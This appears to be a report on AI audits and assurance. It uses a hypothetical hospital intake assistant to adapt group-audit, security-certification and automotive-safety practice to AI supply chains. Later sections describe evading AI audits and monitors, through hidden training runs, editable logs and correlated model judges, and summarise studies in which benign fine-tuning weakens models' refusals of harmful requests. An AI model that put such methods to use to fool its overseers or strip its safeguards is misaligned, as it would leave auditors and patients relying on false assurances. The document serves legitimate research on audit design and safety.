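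By contrast, IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), usually called ISA 600, prohibits the report on the group from referring to the auditor of a subsidiary unless law or regulation requires it. If so, the report must add that the reference does not diminish the group auditor's responsibility. A narrow exception allows a reference to explain why evidence is missing. The group auditor must direct and supervise the other auditors, review their work, and arrange more work if theirs is inadequate.

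An illustration in ISA 600 shows how strict the standard is. A group's total assets are $60 million, of which $15 million is a stake in a foreign company. The group auditor has read the foreign company's audited accounts, including the other auditor's report, but can't get access to the company's records, its managers or its auditor. The group auditor decides that the accounts and report aren't enough evidence, and issues a qualified opinion, which approves the group's accounts "except for the possible effects" of whatever it could not examine.

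| | Divided responsibility (US option) | Sole responsibility (ISA 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report name the other auditor? | Yes, with the share it audited | No, unless law requires it or an explanation of missing evidence needs it |
| Who answers for the subsidiary's audit? | The other auditor | The group auditor |
| Must the group auditor supervise that audit? | No | Yes |
| If the conditions can't be met | Do the work, qualify or withhold the opinion, or withdraw | Get the evidence another way, or qualify or withhold the opinion |

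### The case for each rule

The PCAOB defends dividing responsibility mainly on practical grounds. In the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2022), the board gives the example of a company that buys a subsidiary late in the year. The buyer's auditor may have no time to supervise the subsidiary's auditor, and no access to its staff or papers. If responsibility had to stay with one firm, no firm might be able to give an opinion on the group. Most commenters on the board's 2016 proposal wanted to keep the option because they saw no practical problems serious enough to end it.

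Others objected that the lead auditor is ultimately responsible for the opinion and shouldn't refer to anyone else. Some worried that a lead auditor might divide responsibility to avoid liability. This worry is also the best argument for ISA 600, because an auditor who must answer for a subsidiary has a strong reason to find out what happened there. PwC, however, objected that a draft of the revised ISA 600 would diminish the subsidiary auditor's responsibility and put too much on the group partner alone. The firm feared that confusion about roles could lower audit quality.

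Auditors rarely divide responsibility. The board's staff found 38 opinions that did so in a year of company filings. In three of these cases, the subsidiary had used different accounting rules from its parent, so someone had to convert its figures. One of the auditors may well have checked the conversion, but none of the three filings stated which one. AS 1206 now requires the lead auditor to state who took responsibility for that check.

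US standard-setters also let group auditors of other companies refer to another auditor. This option remains under SAS 149, as Journal of Accountancy's *SAS 149 is coming* explains, although the standard brings the American rules closer to ISA 600 in most respects. SAS 149 applies to group audits for periods ending on or after 15 December 2026.

Both rules link whether readers learn who did the work to who is responsible for it, but these could be decided separately. The Investment Association (2016), which represents British investment managers, wanted reports to describe the nature and extent of other auditors' involvement while the group partner kept overall responsibility. That combination suits C best. C should name B and E so that the hospital can judge how much of the evidence came from them. But C sells the assistant and is the only one of the four parties to have tested it, so naming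 B shouldn't allow C to pass on responsibility for the product's behaviour.

When the PCAOB revised its rules for supervising other auditors, one commenter suggested that in a chain of auditors, the lead auditor could get written confirmation from the first auditor below it that it had supervised the second. According to the SEC notice, the board rejected this because a confirmation alone might not give the lead auditor enough information, especially where the risks were higher. By that reasoning, B's letter about removing patients' names would be a fairly weak basis for a conclusion about medical records.

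### Chips, operating systems and car parts

Engineers who certify the security of computer products face a related problem, because a product's security depends on where people use it. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard also published as ISO/IEC 15408, the developer writes a document called the security target. It defines the target of evaluation, which is the exact hardware, software and guidance that the evaluators will examine. It also lists the threats the product should resist and the developer's assumptions about the product's surroundings. Evaluators accept those assumptions without testing them.

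The evaluation level on a security certificate indicates how thoroughly the evaluators worked, not how dangerous a setting the product can withstand. A buyer who reads only the certificate can easily miss this. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4, the fourth of seven levels of evaluation effort. The requirements it met were written for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for protection against casual or accidental attempts to break in. Those conditions might describe a quiet office network, but hardly a home computer on the internet.

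Smart cards need another device, because one company usually makes the chip and another writes the software that runs on it. Evaluators use a procedure called composite evaluation:

1. One laboratory evaluates the chip. Besides the certificate, it writes a technical report for the next evaluator, which includes what the laboratory learned by attacking the chip.
2. The chip maker gives the software company guidance on using the chip safely, for example by repeating a sensitive calculation to catch tampering.
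3. A second evaluator reads both, checks that the software follows the guidance, and checks that the two security targets are compatible.
4. That evaluator then tests and attacks the finished card, chip and software together.

The second evaluator avoids repeating months of work on the chip but must still attack the combined product, because software can expose a weakness that did not matter when the laboratory tested the chip alone. Attack methods also improve, so in European smart-card practice the chip's technical report must generally be no more than about 18 months old.

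ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, allows something similar. A company that makes a microcontroller (a small computer on a chip) may not know whether the chip will control brakes or windscreen wipers. It can develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". It assumes certain safety requirements and surroundings, designs for them, and writes the assumptions down for its customers. It might assume that a separate circuit will detect within 10 milliseconds if the chip freezes.

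A company that builds a chip into a braking system must check whether each of the chip maker's assumptions holds in that system. If one doesn't, the company has to change the system, have the chip changed, or show that the mismatch does no harm. The chip maker's safety work counts towards the finished brakes only once somebody has done this. People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, handle assumptions in much the same way.

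This suits A because A doesn't know who will download its model or why. A could write "we assume that a deployer will test the model in the languages its users speak", much as a payroll firm lists the controls it expects its customers to have. But ISO 26262 requires the integrator to confirm such assumptions, whereas a SOC auditor doesn't test the customers' controls and nobody else has to. A hospital buying from C should ask for the stricter arrangement, in which C states whether each of A's and B's assumptions holds and how C knows.

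### A carve-out paragraph for the hospital

C can borrow from all of these in its own report. It could write:

> This report covers version 1.3 of our intake assistant as we installed it on 1 September 2026. Firm B supplied the model and trained it on transcripts of nurse interviews. We did not examine how B works, and we exclude B's procedures from this report. We expect B to remove names and record numbers from transcripts before training, to start from the checkpoint that Evaluator E tested, and to tell us before it changes the model. B has confirmed the first two in a letter, but we have not verified them. Before we install a new model file, we compare its hash with the one B sends us and rerun 400 simulated urgent cases. This report does cover the behaviour of the finished assistant, whichever company's work causes it. In our tests, all in English, it referred 388 of 400 urgent cases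 to a nurse. We have not tested other languages, how often it refers patients who do not need a nurse, or whether it still refuses the weapons requests that E used on the original model. We expect the hospital to keep a nurse on duty at the intake desk and to send patients who do not write in English straight to that nurse. If the hospital cannot do both, it should not rely on this report.

The first half is close to an ordinary carve-out, in that it names the supplier, describes the supplier's work, lists the controls the supplier is expected to have and explains how C monitors the supplier. An auditor examining C could test that monitoring by asking for the hash comparisons and the results of past reruns.

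The second half departs from the usual form, in which an accountant could carve out everything that B supplied. C excludes only B's procedures and keeps responsibility for what the assistant does. The last two sentences assign some controls to the hospital. These controls are practical only if the hospital can carry them out, so C should agree on them with the hospital before the sale. A hospital with no nurse at the desk at night would need a different product, or at least a different arrangement for nights.

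### Why a model is not a data centre

A carve-out works for a data centre because its controls are fairly separate from the customer's. If the payroll firm changes a tax calculation, last month's test of whether the data centre's guards check badges is still good evidence.

A model's refusals aren't separate in this way, since B's training and C's instructions can both alter them. No part of the assistant still works exactly as it did when E tested it, so C can't add E's result to its own as if it were an audit of one subsidiary. A lead auditor can disclose that another firm audited 25% of a group's assets, but no such percentage would be meaningful for E's evaluation of the assistant.

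The accountants' method works for some facts about AI suppliers. An auditor could visit B, compare a sample of transcripts before and after cleaning, and report that B removed the names. C could carve out that work and rely on the auditor's report, because nothing C later did to its own software would put the names back. The method also works for the physical security of the company that hosts the assistant, or for whether B keeps a list of its training files, because these records and procedures exist apart from the model's answers. Composite evaluation is the better precedent for behaviour. C, or an evaluator it hires, should use E's report to decide what to test, and then test the finished assistant.

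Carve-outs can also form a chain with nobody at the end of it. Suppose C had written an ordinary carve-out and the hospital wanted to know whether the assistant works in Spanish. It might find these statements:

| Party | Statement | Who is supposed to have checked |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Deployers should test the model in the languages their users speak." | C |
| B | "Our training changed only interview style. Language ability comes from A's model." | A |
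| C | "B supplies the model, and we exclude it from our tests." | B |

All three companies could be honest, but A relies on C, C relies on B, and B relies on A, so none of them takes responsibility for the model. The hospital has a report from each company but no evidence about Spanish. A fourth report would not help if its author also excluded the model.

The hospital can catch this by adapting Deloitte's advice about tables. It lists the properties it cares about down one side and the companies across the top, then enters "checked", "relied on" or "not covered" in each cell. If a row has no "checked", nobody has examined that property. The hospital also has to look at what each company checked, because in the row for weapons requests, E's "checked" would apply only to A's original model.

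Another remedy is to forbid the final seller from carving anything out. Accountants already do this in one kind of report. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a company's managers are responsible for every control in its cybersecurity programme, including those run by third parties, and their description must address all of them. A similar rule for AI would make C describe and answer for the assistant's whole behaviour. The rule might be too costly for a small supplier, and C still could not see A's training data, but it could at least require C to test every property it advertises.

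Even if every company checks its own part, small faults can add up. In accounting, ISA 600 calls this aggregation risk, the probability that errors too small to matter in any one subsidiary will, together with undetected errors, matter for the group. The group auditor therefore sets a stricter limit on errors for each subsidiary than for the group. Suppose the assistant, the hospital's messaging software and the nurses' display each lose 2% of urgent referrals, independently, and each supplier considers 2% acceptable. Only 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, would get through, so the hospital would lose nearly 6% of its urgent referrals even though every supplier stayed within its own limit. Somebody has to send simulated patients through all three systems together and count how many reach a nurse.

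### What readers think an audit means

All these methods depend on readers understanding the wording. Financial auditors have long had evidence that many don't. The difference between what the public expects of auditors and what it believes they do is called the expectation gap.

Brenda Porter (1993) measured it in New Zealand for *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*. She sent a questionnaire to auditors, company officers, people in finance and related professions, and members of the public. It listed 30 possible duties, and asked of each whether auditors already had that duty, whether they should have it, and how well they performed it. She could then divide the gap according to its causes:

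| Cause | Share of the gap | What it might look like with C's report |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors did not have a duty that it would be reasonable to give them | 50% | The hospital expects tests in Spanish, and no standard requires them |
| People expected something unreasonable, such as a guarantee that the company is solvent | 34% | The hospital expects a promise that the assistant will never miss an emergency |
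| People thought auditors performed an existing duty badly | 16% | C marked its 400 conversations carelessly |

The survey is old and covers one country, and the last figure measures what people thought of auditors' work, not its quality. The exact shares probably wouldn't carry over to AI. But the breakdown suggests that a clear scope statement can correct only unreasonable expectations. If the hospital reasonably expects tests in Spanish, telling it that nobody ran any is honest, but the hospital still needs the tests.

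Readers also want more certainty than auditors offer. Marc Epstein and Marshall Geiger (1994) surveyed American investors for *Investor Views of Audit Assurance*. Nearly half wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and more than 70% wanted absolute assurance that they contained no fraud. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, and testing samples cannot provide absolute assurance. C should expect a hospital manager to want similar certainty, since the manager has patients to think about and may never have read a technical evaluation.

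C can fairly easily test whether its paragraph works by showing it to a few hospital managers who have no connection with the product. C could ask them who checked that B removed patients' names, and whether the assistant is safe to use in Spanish. The right answers are that only B has vouched for the removal, and that nobody has tested the assistant in Spanish. If several managers get either answer wrong, C should rewrite the paragraph before selling the assistant.

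## How can an AI audit state its depth and its gaps in a standard form?

C wrote its carve-out paragraph in its own words, and a competing supplier would write a different one. A manager comparing the two would have to work out from the prose how thoroughly each company had checked and what it had left out. A standard form would make the comparison easier. Some proposals grade the depth of the whole audit, while others list the facts every report should contain.

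### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* range from a few weeks of testing to continuous verification strict enough for an arms-control treaty. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the developer's honesty.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | What a reader may conclude |
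|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | One system's dangerous capabilities and basic safeguards | Most of what the company states | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the insides of key systems, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | A sample of the company's own tests, which the auditor repeats, and whether staff follow the company's rules | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | In the areas sampled, the company did what it described |
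| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, training data and safety-related messages | Any system or decision, often as it happens | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The conclusion is very likely true |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Everything relevant to risk, including the verification tools themselves | That nobody has a completely new way to evade them | The conclusion holds even if the company tries to cheat |

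Suppose a developer has secretly trained a stronger model than the one it shows the auditor. An AAL-1 auditor would probably never find out, because it tests the model it is given and accepts the company's written assurances, much as METR did with OpenAI. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly, but would probably also miss the model if its samples didn't cover it. An AAL-3 auditor tracks how the company uses its computing power and should notice a major undisclosed training run. An AAL-4 audit is meant to expose even fairly small undisclosed runs.

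*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its guess was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

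An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high assurance level does not mean that the company is safe.

### What the number leaves out

Two AAL-2 audits may examine entirely different risks. The proposal covers four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. One auditor might spend six months on whether thieves could copy a company's models, and another might spend the same time on whether its chatbot encourages self-harm. Both could report "AAL-2", and a hospital manager who saw only that label would not know which risk the auditor had examined.

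The proposal deals with this by requiring a scope section in the full report, where the auditor lists the risks assessed, the exclusions and the reason for each exclusion, such as lack of money or the company's refusal to give access. So the danger arises mainly when someone copies the number into a brochure and leaves out the rest. A company may publish a summary, but the auditor should then attest that it is fair, which would not have been possible for C's original brochure.

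A single level also covers both access to the model and knowledge of the company, though an audit may go deep on only one. E had A's complete weights, which is deeper access than AAL-1 usually involves. But E tested for only five days, interviewed nobody at A and examined none of A's decisions. If E called its work AAL-1, readers would assume it had some knowledge of how A operates. E would do better to describe what it did without claiming a level.

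### Three grades instead of one

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading three aspects of an audit separately. Their protocol, from September 2026, is for AI agents, meaning systems that use tools and act with little supervision. An auditor gives each aspect a grade from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what do the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system? | Evidence: who could have altered the records undetected? |
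|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the system, whose own account is the evidence |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different model version, but some shared tools, guardrails or hosting | The company that runs or hosts the system, through its ordinary logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Only someone who falsified a record before signing it, because an outside witness holds proof of later changes |
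| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component; a fixed program that anyone can rerun may do the key checks | Only someone who broke the attested hardware that produced the records |

The substrate grade is the least familiar. Auditors increasingly use one language model to check another, and two models from the same family tend to miss the same things. Suppose each misses a certain kind of fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ. The chance that both miss it is

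p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 10% and the misses are independent, both models miss 1% of such faults. With a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 they both miss 10%, so the second model adds nothing. Using more models helps less than one might expect, because n equally correlated reviewers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, that never reaches two, however many models the auditor adds. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding by Kohli that nine language-model judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which would imply a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, not auditing systems, so the figure may not carry over.

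The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved good report has to defeat only one of the protections. Suppose a regulator appoints the auditor (grade 3), but the auditor uses the audited company's own model (grade 0) to review the system's own account of its behaviour (grade 0). A grade of 0 describes this audit better than the average of 1, because the auditor would share the system's blind spots and accept whatever the system wrote.

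An audit's evidence grade is likewise that of the weakest record its conclusion depends on, however many records it uses. Suppose ten logs are secure but someone could have rewritten an eleventh. If changing the eleventh log would change the conclusion, the audit's evidence gets that log's grade.

A secure record can still be incomplete. A company that sells verification services pointed this out in an October response, after applying the protocol to its own records. It had hashed public web pages with a tool that stopped reading at about 8 megabytes, and had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because the tool might have read only part of the page. The company can sign a correct hash of a partial page, but that hash is evidence only about the part the tool read.

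Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore added a rule that every record a conclusion depends on should state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. If a record doesn't state its scope, the auditor may use it only for what was observed, whatever its evidence grade.

### Grading an audit of the intake assistant

Suppose C pays an audit firm to check the claim that "in October, the assistant flagged every urgent patient, and every flag reached the nurses' screen". The firm would grade its own audit as follows:

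1. The firm is separate from C, but C pays it. The principal grade is 2.
2. The firm uses another vendor's model, with its own tools, to reread the conversations and pick out urgent patients. The substrate grade is 2.
3. C's software signs each conversation and sends proof to an outside witness, so the conversations have an evidence grade of 2. The log of what appeared on the nurses' screen is an ordinary file that C's hosting company can edit, so it has a grade of 1. The claim depends on both, and the evidence grade is 1.

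The result is (2, 2, 1), with an overall grade of 1. If a flag failed to appear and someone at the hosting company later added it to the screen log, the firm would see a complete record, and the signatures on the conversations would not reveal the change. C could fix this by signing the screen log too. The firm could instead limit its conclusion to whether the assistant flagged the right patients, which would raise the grade to 2 because that conclusion doesn't depend on the screen log.

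There is also a problem of scope. The firm's export tool stops at 10,000 conversations, and patients held 14,200 in October. The exported file doesn't indicate that anything is missing. If patients arrived at a steady rate, the firm saw nothing after about 22 October, and if C updated the assistant on the 25th, the firm never saw the new version. The firm may draw conclusions about those 10,000 conversations, but not about October. Its report could put all this in a few lines:

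> Independence: principal 2, substrate 2, evidence 1; overall grade 1. The screen log limits the grade, because C's hosting company could have edited it. We examined the first 10,000 of 14,200 conversations in October. We excluded the other 4,200 because our export tool reached its limit, and we draw no conclusion about them.

The protocol requires auditors to publish all three grades because audits with the same overall grade can differ widely in which faults they find. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this by calculating how often different audits would catch and report faults in an imaginary agent that checks invoices. An in-house team with unrelated AI tools and attested records scores (1, 3, 3), and a regulator's auditor with equally unrelated tools but ordinary logs scores (3, 3, 1). Both have an overall grade of 1. In the calculation, the in-house team reported at least 51.6% of every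 kind of fault that the agent had missed. The regulator's auditor did much better on two kinds of fault but found none of the other two, because they would not appear in ordinary logs. These percentages follow from values that the researchers chose, so they can't be used to predict the results of real audits.

As with an attested test, even (3, 3, 3) would not mean that the auditor had asked the right question.

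### Checklists for reports

Grades also can't convey most of what a reader needs to know about a test, such as how many questions it had or who wrote them. Several groups have proposed checklists for reporting these details.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its standard form, the audit card, on 25 earlier papers. An audit card covers six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what might have compromised their integrity (such as who chose and paid them), and who reviewed the work. The auditors also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. They can put this in an existing report instead of writing a separate document.

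Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on integrity. Only three gave any details about conflicts of interest, contracts or how the company selected evaluators, and those details mostly concerned people hired for comparison with the model. None stated what would make its results obsolete. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that disclosed and justified a lack of outside review would get full marks for that feature. METR's later reports, which include pages on access and vetoes, would probably score much higher on integrity.

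STREAM is narrower and more detailed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction, the elicitation, the results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who all helped write the standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They scored each benchmark separately, since some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test:

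| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one benchmark, 8 of 22 on another |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any benchmark |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any benchmark |
| Best practice found anywhere in the three | 16 of 23 |

Going by the last row, each company could improve a good deal by copying the others. But no report met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what results would have changed its conclusion. All three reports predate the standard, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so the scores may not describe current practice.

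*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published results and fills in as much of a standard record as it can. The software also traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced section of one version of that benchmark.

Evaluators can leave fields on an Evaluation Card empty, and an empty field is best read as making no claim. If the temperature is missing, for instance, the reader shouldn't assume that the evaluator used the default. A scope statement would list the temperature as "not covered". Across about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that another evaluator would need to repeat the test. Some of those settings may exist in documents that the software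 didn't read.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, adds disclosure requirements, mostly about the relationship between evaluator and developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* summarises it as covering the evaluator's identity, the scope, limits on access and constraints on publication, and notes that evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. STREAM has no criterion for conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks and helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by stating which configurations it could use, whether its access was too limited, who funded the work, and whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. Developers can have confidential business information removed, but they cannot have results removed for being unfavourable.

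An audit can state some of its depth and gaps briefly. At the top of its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio states that it tested two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content turned off. Readers can tell from this that the scores describe the model without that filter and that SecureBio had about a week for testing.

### Is a standard form worth the trouble?

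The most obvious objection is the money and time required. A small supplier like C probably can't afford even an AAL-1 audit, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that filling in a card takes time from auditors who often have too little. But the evaluator already knows most of what goes on the card, such as who paid and which version it tested. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could fill some gaps by copying the number of questions or the human experts' score from a benchmark's original paper. These constraints are a good reason not to demand deep audits of everyone, but they hardly justify not disclosing that an audit was shallow.

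The objection that standard forms encourage box-ticking is harder to answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that companies will optimise for whatever a standard measures, and that rigid standards lead to audits that follow the procedure and miss the risk. If standards are too loose, though, companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also favours templates but wants them to stay flexible. UK AISI lists how flexible they should be as an open question. Requiring a reason with each entry probably helps, because it is harder to explain why 400 cases in English are enough for a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients than to tick "limitations discussed".

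The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency by default, although some details are dangerous to publish. A full account of a weapons-related evaluation could contain instructions for making weapons, and a full account of a jailbreak would help people repeat it. The institute wants evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the system and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators may withhold hazardous data, attack methods, and test questions that could leak into training data. The institute also recommends different versions of a report for different readers. The developer might get the working jailbreak, a government institute most of the details, and the public a general description.

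This seems right to us, because an evaluator can nearly always say that something is missing, and roughly what, without revealing it. E could keep its 500 requests secret and still publish how it wrote them, what topics they cover and one harmless invented example. STREAM has a similar rule for developers. A developer that withholds a detail for security reasons can still get credit for it by showing it to an outside party who publicly vouches for it. Readers then rely on that party, as they did on METR for the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Nobody has settled how much of a test set to withhold. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion, since developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training.

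The last objection is that standard forms make different results look comparable. Reed and colleagues give an example. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. If two forms both had a field called "Virology Capabilities Test", an auditor could truthfully enter 59% for o3 on one and 44% on the other.

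A more detailed form helps, since a field for question type would have shown the difference. But results can differ even when the labels match. Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases where more than one organisation had reported the same metric. Chance can also account for small gaps. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better.

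The hospital manager can therefore use two suppliers' forms to see what each supplier tested and left out, but should be wary of using them to decide whose assistant is better. To compare the assistants, the hospital should give both the same simulated patients and have the same nurse mark the results.

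## Which upstream results survive fine-tuning?

Suppose B fills in one of these forms for its own model and wants to copy E's count of 490 refusals out of 500. B shouldn't assume the count still holds, because it has changed the weights since E's test by fine-tuning on interviews about rashes and chest pain. Those interviews have nothing to do with weapons, so it's reasonable to guess that the model refuses as reliably as before, but experiments have proved such guesses wrong too often for B to rely on this one.

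### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Each of B's training examples pairs a patient's message with the reply that a nurse gave. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce those replies. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

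where θ stands for the original weights, and each example i has a system prompt s, a user's message u and a reply a. The sum covers B's examples and nothing else. If none of them contains a request for a weapon, a change that improves the nurse's replies but damages the refusals carries no penalty.

In the same paper, Qi and colleagues found that harmless data can do this damage. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers, and sent it 330 requests for things that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave 31.8% of the responses the worst possible score for harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than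 for other subjects, so a model that still refuses to help with weapons might help with fraud.

The content of the new data seems to matter more than the mechanics of training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model answer the questions in two training sets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one fine-tuned on the original answers.

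Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own safety-trained version of Llama 2, so they knew exactly which examples had taught it to refuse. The model's harmfulness rate was 3.33% before fine-tuning, 32.33% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and 29.67% after fine-tuning on a set of chat conversations with summaries. Fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples in list format raised the rate to 69.67%.

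"Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning" argues that refusals break more easily when the new data resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. The evidence is suggestive. When the model had learned to refuse from 5,000 examples chosen for their similarity to Alpaca, its rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 44.67%, compared with 39.67% for 5,000 dissimilar examples. But with only 1,000 examples, a random selection did worse than either. Even if the finding holds, a developer B that fine-tunes A's model could use it to predict its own result only if A published its safety training data.

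### How much safety is lost

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and a similar dataset, Dolly. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data and repeated each run with five random seeds (a seed fixes the chance elements of training). They tested 150 checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the fine-tuned models complied substantially more often than the originals.

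The size of the increase in compliance depended on details that most developers would ignore. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through Dolly complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A higher temperature made the Llama models comply more often on average, but made no clear difference to the Mistral models. B should therefore test the exact file it ships, several times, at the temperature C will use. A result for last month's training run doesn't cover this month's, even if the data and method are the same.

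Good performance on the fine-tuning task does not show that a model still refuses harmful requests as reliably as it did before. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. The models averaged 90.06% accuracy on these tasks, but their average attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, rose from 32.21% to 39.91%.

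B can't just subtract those 7.7 points from E's 98%, because the change varied widely around that average. Learning to sort news raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's attack success rate from about 41% to 60% but lowered GLM-4-9B's from about 23% to 20%. The rate fell in three of the 20 combinations of model and task.

The choice of judge matters even more. The main judge counted about 43% of attacks on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as successful, but a second judge counted only 80 successes in a sample of 2,400, or about 3%. Fine-tuning made the model less safe by both judges' scores, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. To compare its result with E's, B has to use E's scoring rules.

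These researchers trained their own models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead audited models that other people had fine-tuned and published, mostly on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They compared each model with a related official instruction-tuned version on 15 public benchmarks. The table gives the average change in points, where negative numbers are worse in every column.

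| Original model | Derivatives tested | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

Refusals of harmful requests did not fall on average in two of the four families. The average drop of 4.9 points shrinks to 3.1 without one of the eight Llama derivatives, which was the model before instruction tuning. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models instead of a random sample, and included some that people had deliberately made unsafe. Their three AI judges all agreed on only 22.4% of the labels, so small differences are weak evidence of a change.

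Fine-tuning can raise a model's safety score and still make it unsuitable for an intake desk, because the model may also refuse more harmless requests. One Qwen derivative became 18.5 points better at refusing harmful requests, but its score for accepting harmless ones fell by 29.7 points.

Fraser and colleagues found another exception. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. OpenAI checks models fine-tuned there against its usage policies and may add protections that outsiders can't see. But the fine-tuned model produced some insults and threats of a kind that the original had not. B trains on its own computers, without a provider's checks or added protections.

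Fine-tuning can also weaken guard models, which screen a model's requests or answers for harmful content. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.1% of the time after guard models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, up from 9.2%.

### Compression and merging

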